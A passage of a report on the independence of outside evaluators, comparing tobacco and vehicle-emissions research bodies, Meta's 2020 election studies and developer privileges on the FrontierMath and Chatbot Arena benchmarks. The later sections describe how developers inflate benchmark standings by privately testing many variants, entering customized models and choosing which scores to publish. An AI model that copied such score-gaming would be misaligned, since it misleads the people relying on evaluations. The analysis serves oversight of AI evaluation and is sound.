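Some of the center's research had worse problems. One of its studies concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, but congressional investigators found altered and fabricated data in it. In an earlier study by the same organization, the industry's trade association had chosen the sites where researchers measured smoke.

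Companies could also influence a study through its analysis. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes how R.J. Reynolds helped design and carry out a study of smoke exposure without clear disclosure. The researchers combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't, which let the industry say that exposure at work was low compared with exposure at home. Presented differently, the same data showed significant exposure at work.

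The tobacco companies closed the center under their 1998 settlement with US states. Two years later, Philip Morris started a research program with outside reviewers and a similar structure. *Tobacco Company Efforts* quotes a university president who stopped a colleague from applying to the program. He accepted that the company didn't plan to control publications, but objected that it kept "final approval" of grants after peer review. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)*, Philip Morris ended the program in 2008.

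### Which differences mattered

HEI and the tobacco center differed in too many ways for the two cases to show which difference mattered. Executive approval is the most obvious candidate, given the contrast between the center's two streams. HEI's duty to publish everything probably matters too, because it rules out paying for ten studies and releasing only the three most favorable.

I suspect that having funders with opposing interests matters at least as much. If vehicle makers had tried to fill HEI's board with friendly scientists, the EPA could have refused to agree. The tobacco companies had no such opponent inside their center. They competed for customers, but they all wanted the same answer about smoke. Pooling money from several companies therefore doesn't balance their interests unless they want different results.

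HEI's sponsors also had less control over the evidence than an AI developer, which controls the model that evaluators need to test. Vehicle makers couldn't stop researchers from measuring the air or using death records. In the reanalysis, the data belonged to the original researchers and their institutions, and those researchers signed an agreement with HEI and Krewski's team that set out the team's access.

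### A pooled fund for AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie use ($19 billion to $100 billion per company).

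An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate after a set period with one company. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

| Feature | Health Effects Institute | Center for Indoor Air Research | Proposed AI Assessment Fund |
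|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Regulator and industry, about half each | Tobacco companies | Mostly AI developers, perhaps with philanthropic gifts |
| Board | Both sides must agree on it | Tobacco executives | Independent nonprofit, with no rule for appointing its board |
| Choice of projects or evaluators | Committee without sponsors' employees | Scientists in one stream, executives in the other | The fund |
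| Separate review of results | Yes | None that Bero describes | None proposed |
| Duty to publish all results | Yes | None that Bero describes | None proposed |

The proposal would prevent a developer from responding to a harsh report by canceling the evaluator's contract, because the developer would no longer hold the contract. On most other features, though, the plan either is closer to the tobacco center than to the Health Effects Institute or leaves the details open. Developers compete with one another, but they may share an interest in showing that frontier AI is safe enough to sell. Without a regulator or another funder with opposing interests, the nonprofit's board would have to resist that shared interest alone.

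A developer could still withhold access. If five companies contribute equally and one leaves after a bad report, the fund loses 20% of its money but all of its early access to that company's models. Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators need sufficient access, but they don't say who would compel a company to provide it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reserves its highest grade of auditor independence for auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and who have enforceable access rights. The proposed fund would meet only the appointment and payment requirements, and only if it were truly separate from the companies.

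In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that putting a nonprofit between AI companies and evaluators is enough. He finds that investors in AI companies fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. His map of these ties doesn't show that they changed any findings, and he says the problem is partly one of public trust. But the ties would make HEI's conflict checks hard to copy. HEI could look abroad for a team with no close ties to the dispute, whereas there are few frontier AI evaluators to choose from.

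A newer proposal is closer to HEI because it would give the government a say alongside the industry. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh call for a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors and assigns them to audits, with fees from companies that opt in. But a company that expects a bad audit could stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh also warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence, so the government might not be a reliable counterweight.

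### What exists by late 2026

No pooled fund yet appears to choose and pay the evaluators who test frontier developers. The closest industry equivalent is the AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023. It has a little over $10 million in total, about the low-end contribution from one company to the proposed fund. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The AI Safety Fund gives research grants, including some to improve methods for outside evaluation, but it doesn't assign auditors to companies.

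Its firewall has also weakened. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, first ran the fund, and Koivula and Tlaie cite that arrangement as a precedent. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, now manages the fund directly. That doesn't mean the fund's grants are biased, but a future fund would need a plan for replacing its administrator without handing control to the industry.

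Philanthropists are trying a different approach. In October 2026, a nonprofit called SFC offered $5 million to $20 million for inspections of frontier labs, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026). An independent auditor would lead each inspection and hire a rival lab to supply experts and computing power. The rival might notice problems that an outsider would miss, and it has little reason to protect a competitor. But labs that take turns inspecting each other might go easy on each other, and the inspected lab has to consent. At least $5 million would come from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, so the overlap that worries Bak-Coleman applies here too.

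Developers can pool money for outside review. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports a $15 million effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. A mistake in a proof is embarrassing but unlikely to delay a product, so the effort is weak evidence about whether the companies would fund safety tests on the same terms.

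AI labs seem to be moving toward hiring their safety auditors directly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Unless the labs let someone else choose and pay the auditors, these audits will begin with the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's reforms were meant to remove.

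## Meta's 2020 election studies: outside scientists, company data and company staff

Researchers who study a social media platform depend on the company that runs it, because the company holds the records of what each user saw and usually decides who may run experiments there. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta (then called Facebook) let a group of academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics negotiated strong protections for their analysis and text, but Meta still controlled the platforms and changed Facebook's news feed while the experiments were running.

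### How the partnership worked

Meta found its partners through Social Science One, which arranges research partnerships between companies and academics. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, Social Science One's founders recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more academics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, the team recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds. The research organization NORC surveyed the volunteers before and after the election. Meta paid for the project, and its employees helped design the studies, collected the platform data and ran analyses on it.

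The academics took no money from Meta, but this safeguard made them more dependent on the company for data. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor and the project's official observer, explained in an interview that academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). This team refused to become employees, so its members never had individual users' records on their own computers. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

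| Stage | Safeguard | What Meta still controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Academics had control over the research design | Which changes to the feed were allowed, and refusals on privacy or legal grounds |
| Data | Academics could check the code | The raw data, and the software that labeled users and posts |
| Analysis | Preregistered plans, with the lead academics having the final say | The computers and staff that ran the analyses |
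| Timing | Both sides agreed on the order of the papers | Much of the advice about which papers to finish first |
| Publication | Lead academics had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block a paper because of its findings | Its own public statements about the results |
| The platforms | None | Any change to the feed during the study |

The project had a few other protections. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first papers until a few weeks before publication, and the academics hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. Wagner observed 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews.

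### The feed experiments

*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments on what people saw in their feeds.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random group of volunteers from the usual algorithm-ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers detected no change in political attitudes. In the second experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds reduced their knowledge of the news but did not significantly affect polarization.

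The third experiment tested "echo chambers", in which people mostly see content from those who share their politics. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users from September 24 to December 23, 2020. For a random half of them, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed. Like-minded sources made up 36% of what this group saw, or 92 posts on a typical day, compared with 54%, or 143 posts, in the control group.

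Nyhan and colleagues then compared the two groups on eight measures they had named in advance. These included ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to only about the 55th percentile.

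But the experiment lasted only three months, near the end of a bitter campaign, and most participants had presumably used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that like-minded content could have polarized people earlier, even if seeing less of it in late 2020 did not reverse the effect. They also chose to reduce such content rather than increase it, for ethical reasons, and note that an increase might have had a larger effect.

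Later papers from the project reported similar results. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), the team removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election and found no detectable effects. A July 2026 paper found that most users rarely saw posts from untrustworthy sources and that removing those posts did not measurably change beliefs, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

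### How Meta described the results

On the day the first papers appeared, Meta published *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs. Clegg wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that the platforms' main features "alone" make people more hostile to the other party, or that they do much to change political attitudes.

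The word "alone" makes the first part hard to dispute, and Wagner said that nobody serious had argued otherwise. The second part goes further than the experiments, which tested particular changes to the feed over a few months, not Facebook's overall effect on politics. Stroud and Tucker were more careful in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, where they said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes, but that they did not know why. Perhaps the change was too short, or the platforms had been around for too long.

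Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the evidence, and said *Science* had objected to them too. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. The academics could protect their own text and, in this case, delay Meta's, but they had no power to change what Meta's statement said. Headlines such as "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics" were closer to Clegg's reading than to the academics', so a casual reader could easily have come away with the company's version.

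### Independence by permission

Clegg wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner found the research rigorous and trustworthy, and thought much of it would have been impossible without Meta. But he called the project "independence by permission" and concluded that it should not be a model for future work with companies.

One reason was that Meta limited which questions the academics could study. Some of them wanted to build and test new features that might reduce polarization, but Meta allowed only experiments that needed no such engineering, such as asking people to deactivate their accounts or showing them a chronological feed. The studies can therefore show that several simple changes had little effect, but not whether a better design would have had more.

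Another reason was that the academics had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. The academics working on one paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used network data after all, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. But he saw Meta's researchers readily suggest methods, and the academics made the final choice.

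Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers before the others. This order had an innocent reason, since experiments are easier to analyze than studies that combine several kinds of data. But the order of publication can mislead readers for years, even if every paper eventually appears. The release had already missed the team's planned date of summer 2021, reported by the journalist Mathew Ingram, and papers were still coming out in 2026.

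Team members González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agree in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* that companies have too much power over access to data. But they strongly dispute claims that the academics let Meta control how they coded their variables, or that the project was part of an effort to absolve the platforms of responsibility. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings harder to replicate.

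The critics are right to question the categories. Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook classifier, a program that sorts users or posts into groups, to label users liberal or conservative. Another classifier identified political posts. In the supplement to the advertising study, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report that about 17% of the English-language posts this second classifier labeled political were not, and that it missed about 18% of those that were. If the classifier for political leaning made many mistakes, the echo-chamber experiment removed less like-minded content than its figures suggest, which would make a null result more likely.

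However, Nyhan and colleagues compared the classifier's labels with users' own reports of their politics. They also took their attitude measures from surveys that NORC ran, so Meta's software could not have produced those answers. Meta had some influence over the variables, but much less than full control.

### The feed changed during the experiment

After the November 2020 election, Facebook made temporary changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) counted 63 of these "break-glass" changes during the chronological-feed experiment and noted that the published paper on that experiment did not report them.

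They matter because of what the experiment compared. Suppose that the ordinary algorithmic feed shows a user $A$ untrustworthy posts a week and a chronological feed shows $C$. Researchers want to know $A - C$, the difference the algorithm normally makes. Now suppose the company adjusts the algorithm during the study so that it shows $r$ fewer untrustworthy posts, while the chronological feed stays the same. The experiment then measures

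$$(A - r) - C = (A - C) - r$$

The algorithm looks better than it normally is by $r$ posts a week. This can happen even if the academics assign users at random, follow their registered plan, and report every number accurately. Their result is correct for the feed Facebook ran in late 2020, but readers are likely to apply it to Facebook's usual feed.

To estimate the size of the problem, Bagchi and colleagues used other Meta data on how often people viewed links to news sites. The share of views going to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021. In the original experiment, the algorithmic feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that difference.

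A rough calculation suggests how much. Set the chronological feed's share at 100, which puts the algorithmic feed at 59.1. If the changes cut the algorithm's share by 24% from election day onward, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without them, the algorithm's average would have been

$$\frac{59.1}{\tfrac{40}{91} + \tfrac{51}{91}\times 0.76} \approx 68$$

The ordinary algorithm would then have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, not 41%. Even if the cut had covered all 91 days, the figure would have been 22%. On these assumptions, the changes explain only part of the algorithm's advantage.

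The 24% figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing Facebook before and after the election, with no control group. People may have read more mainstream news while officials counted the votes, which would lower the untrustworthy share even if the algorithm had stayed the same. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the effect. They also defined untrustworthy sources differently from the original study.

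The effect of the changes on the findings about attitudes is harder to determine. If the ordinary feed makes people more hostile and the emergency feed did so less, comparing the emergency feed with a chronological one would understate the ordinary feed's harm. Nobody has measured how large that effect was. The echo-chamber experiment ran on the same dates but is probably less vulnerable, because both of its groups used the algorithmic feed and the changes should have affected them similarly. Nyhan and colleagues wrote that the control group's feed "was not systematically altered", which accurately describes what the researchers did but omits that Meta was altering the feed for users in general.

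*Science* published the critique in September 2024 with an editorial warning readers about it. According to Australia's ADM+S Centre, the original researchers accepted in their reply that the results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm differently, but maintained that their findings still held. In their 2023 paper, they had already cautioned in general terms that a different ranking system could have produced different results, but readers could not tell from that caution that the system had changed partway through.

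Meta said it had been transparent with the academics about its actions during the study, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. If so, the academics were partly responsible for the omission and could have fixed it, since they had final say over the text.

### Why preregistration did not help

In drug trials, preregistration seems to reduce the sponsorship effect by making it harder for researchers to change their question after seeing the results. Guess and Nyhan's teams both registered their plans in advance, but those plans didn't bind Meta, which changed the conditions of the experiment. A platform can update its algorithm on any day of a study, whereas a drug company can't alter a pill that patients have already taken. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence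 on academic research*, argue more broadly that preregistration can't remove a company's influence over the choice of questions or the supply of data, because both come before the plan.

Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could conceivably improve its algorithm because it knows researchers are watching. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and it had an obvious reason to act against false claims of fraud after the election. But outsiders would struggle to tell the two motives apart, since the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

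Some remedies are fairly simple. A company could give researchers a dated log of every significant change and let them publish it. It could also keep a small random group of users on the old algorithm, so that researchers could measure $r$ directly. In November 2020, that group would have been more exposed to claims of a stolen election, so a log would have been easier to defend. An AI developer has an easier job because it can keep one version of a model unchanged throughout a test, though it would also need to freeze the filters and monitoring software around the model.

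Another approach is to give researchers a legal right to data, so they don't need a company's permission. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to share internal data with approved researchers. Heiss and Freiling report that many platforms have so far interpreted the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without clear explanation.

### The Social Science One error

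Even data that a company shares willingly can contain errors that are hard to detect. Facebook gave data to Social Science One so that academics could study Facebook's effects on democracy. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* recounts that the company later admitted it had accidentally left out American users whose political leaning it could not detect. They made up almost half of its US users. At least 110 researchers had already received the data and had to recheck their work when the corrected version arrived.

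Suppose, with invented figures, that political news makes up 10% of what the included half of users see and 2% of what the missing half see. The true average is 6%, but a researcher with the incomplete file would calculate 10%. Every record in the file could be accurate, so nothing would look odd. Preregistering the analysis or rerunning the code would not help, because a second team would get the same wrong answer from the same file.

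Leaving out less political users would tend to make Facebook look more politically divided, so the error probably wasn't designed to make the company look good. The error is better evidence of the risk of relying on one data supplier than of bias. A total from a separate source, such as the number of US users the file should cover, would let researchers notice that half were missing. The same check would be useful when an AI developer selects the datasets for an outside investigation, as OpenAI did for METR in 2026.

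### Did Meta's involvement change the findings?

A few researchers have run feed experiments without a platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a tool that reorders posts on X (formerly Twitter) as people view them. In a preregistered ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants during the 2024 campaign, showing people more or fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes changed their feelings toward the other party. Another experiment, also run without the company's involvement, found that X's algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026).

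The contrast between these studies and the Meta experiments doesn't show that researchers miss effects when the company is involved, because these studies also used a different platform, in different years, and tested different changes. Piccardi's team targeted hostile posts, while Nyhan's reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including family news. The researchers behind the second X study suspected that the Meta experiments found nothing because an algorithm's early influence lasts after someone turns it off, which would explain the difference without any bias on Meta's part.

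Beyond the 2020 project, industry ties seem to be related to which questions social media researchers ask. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 social media papers in leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% of the papers disclosed an industry tie. Ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms shape what spreads. Academics may have chosen those subjects for their own reasons, and the analysis did not test whether ties changed any result. Still, the pattern resembles what Wagner saw inside the 2020 project, where Meta left the academics free to report what they found but limited what they could test.

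## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: developer privileges in AI benchmarks

Nobody could reliably measure how much Meta's involvement shifted the findings of its election studies. A developer's influence is easier to measure in benchmarks, because each AI model gets a score and any advantage its developer has should raise that score. Safety reviews usually end in written judgments, which are much harder to compare.

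FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking the public which of two answers is better. Both mainly measure ability, not safety. But in each case some developers had privileges that others lacked, and enough data is public to estimate how much those privileges helped.

### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which were new and mostly unpublished, so models couldn't have found the answers online. A program checks each answer, which leaves little room for a grader to favor a developer's model.

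A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for the next-best model. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

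Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell them the sponsor was an AI company, and that it should have done so more systematically. It promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them to guide o3's development. If that is right, OpenAI's access gave o3 no advantage. But even without training on the problems, a company that has them could test ten candidate versions of a model and release the one that scores best. OpenAI's competitors couldn't do this with FrontierMath because they had no copy.

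### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch ran its own test. The model solved about 10% of the problems, according to Candid.Technology.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{180}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{290}}\approx 3.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

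A gap of 15 points is about four times that.

There are several innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) or more computing power. The 180 problems came from an earlier edition of the test and may have been easier. OpenAI had also said at the announcement that o3 passed 25% only in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each problem.

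The released model was also different. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had tuned it for cost and speed, according to Candid.Technology. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, found that the released o3 also did significantly worse than the December version on that test (The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*). Access to FrontierMath problems can't explain a drop on another organization's test, so I think changes to the model and its computing budget probably account for much of the gap.

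Extra attempts alone can raise a score substantially. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in an average run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs. The gain from 32 attempts would be smaller in practice, because a model that produces several different answers also has to pick the right one.

The drop from 25% to 10% is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI gained from seeing the problems, but better evidence of how much freedom a developer has when it runs a test itself. People who saw 25% next to 2% could not tell how much of the lead came from the model and how much from the settings.

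### What the held-out problems show

A held-out set is a group of questions that the evaluator keeps from the developer. If the developer has trained or tuned its model on the questions it can see, the model should do better on those than on the held-out ones.

FrontierMath consists of the original problems, in Tiers 1–3, and a smaller, harder set called Tier 4. OpenAI commissioned both. By 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Withholding the other 20 Tier 4 problems entirely is a stronger safeguard than withholding only the solutions to 53 problems in Tiers 1–3.

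Epoch AI has published the split for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (several runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
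| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI reasonably concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". But the comparison is reliable only if the two groups of problems are equally hard, and they may not be. If they were, and access made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would appear only about 3% of the time. If the held-out problems were easier, that could hide a modest advantage on the others.

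Faulty problems may also have affected the comparison. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If errors were more common among the 28 problems that OpenAI had, they would have lowered its models' scores on those problems.

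In Tiers 1–3, scores were higher on the problems the developer could access than on the held-out ones, as one would expect if access helped. The difference isn't statistically significant: the 95% interval runs from about 5 points in favor of the held-out problems to 25 points in favor of the others. But with only 53 held-out problems, the test could easily miss a ten-point advantage.

Epoch could learn more by making the same comparison for Google's or Anthropic's models, since those companies had neither set of solutions. If their models also do better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, those problems are easier. If only OpenAI's models do relatively well on the problems OpenAI owns, access probably helped. Assigning problems to the held-out set at random would also make the comparison fairer.

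Even a held-out set doesn't stay completely secret, because anyone testing a closed model has to send it the questions. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the held-out problems, but not their solutions, passed through OpenAI's servers. There is no sign that OpenAI took advantage of this access.

Any advantage OpenAI had from its access did not keep it in first place. On the corrected Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The faulty problems may have affected scores more than OpenAI's access did. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5% with the corrections.

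### Later arrangements at Epoch

Epoch has since worked with developers on several terms. In July 2025 xAI paid it to evaluate the Grok 4 model and provided computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. It reported a Tier 4 score of 2%, and generally counted a problem as wrong when xAI's system failed to respond. One bad score for a paying client is some evidence of independence, though not proof, because an evaluator under the client's influence would have been tempted to soften it.

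Newer benchmarks avoid the answer-key problem by using questions that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems, launched in July 2026, that Epoch alone owns. Anyone can buy the programs that check proposed solutions, but only OpenAI had done so by the launch.

Another set, in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), contains 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch published the code and gave each model one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. An unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Epoch then let it try again with bigger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000. Epoch reported the extra solutions separately and kept the official score at two out of 68 (3%), so the later attempts could not inflate it.

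A developer can still choose which numbers to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked changes to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. On Tier 4, the post first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, then at 78%, and later at 83%. The corrected test has 41 private Tier 4 problems, so these scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI said it was fixing the numbers to give its best estimate of each model's performance, and some of its changes on another test favored Anthropic. The episode is weak evidence of bias, but the lowest figure for Fable 5.1 was online within hours of launch, when many people were probably reading the post.

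### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

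$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%. The top models' scores are often close, so a few points can change their order.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million of these contests and found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model at once under false names. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers could withdraw versions that did badly, and the public never saw those scores, a practice similar to the selective publication of drug trials.

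Data access was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from the contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for the small developer Reka. This data is useful because it shows what Arena's users ask. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

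Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how often its model appeared. They disclosed this conflict of interest. It is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't change the counts.

### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a developer submits 27 versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. Their measured scores will differ because different users rate each version against different opponents. The 95% intervals for Singh and colleagues' own trial entries were about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10.

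One score has about a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is

$$1-0.9772^{27}\approx 46\%$$

On average, the highest of 27 such scores is about 2.0 standard errors above the true score. The developer would therefore publish a score of about 1,220, even though none of its models has a true score above 1,200. A rival that entered only one model, with a true score of 1,210, would usually rank lower.

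Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score.

The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulations are inconsistent, showing a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. For ten versions to produce a gain of 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65, far more than the noise in a real entry.

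Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is roughly compatible with the 20 points in the example, because more votes mean less noise. For evenly matched models, the standard error after $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6 at 3,000. At 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would therefore score about 14 points too high.

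Arena also said that the effect fades as new votes come in. If a version gets a 20-point bonus from luck in the 1,000 votes used to select it, another 2,000 votes shrink that bonus to about 7 points. If Arena counts only the new votes, the bonus disappears. The new votes work like a held-out test set because the developer couldn't have used them to choose its entry.

Fresh votes don't remove every benefit of private testing, though. When versions really differ, a developer can find the one that Arena's users like best, and fresh votes will confirm that preference. In a second trial, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that luck would rarely produce. Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best models. That is true if the version voters prefer is also better at the work people use models for, but a version can also win because voters like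 its style.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena was not the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

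### Arena's reply and its new rules

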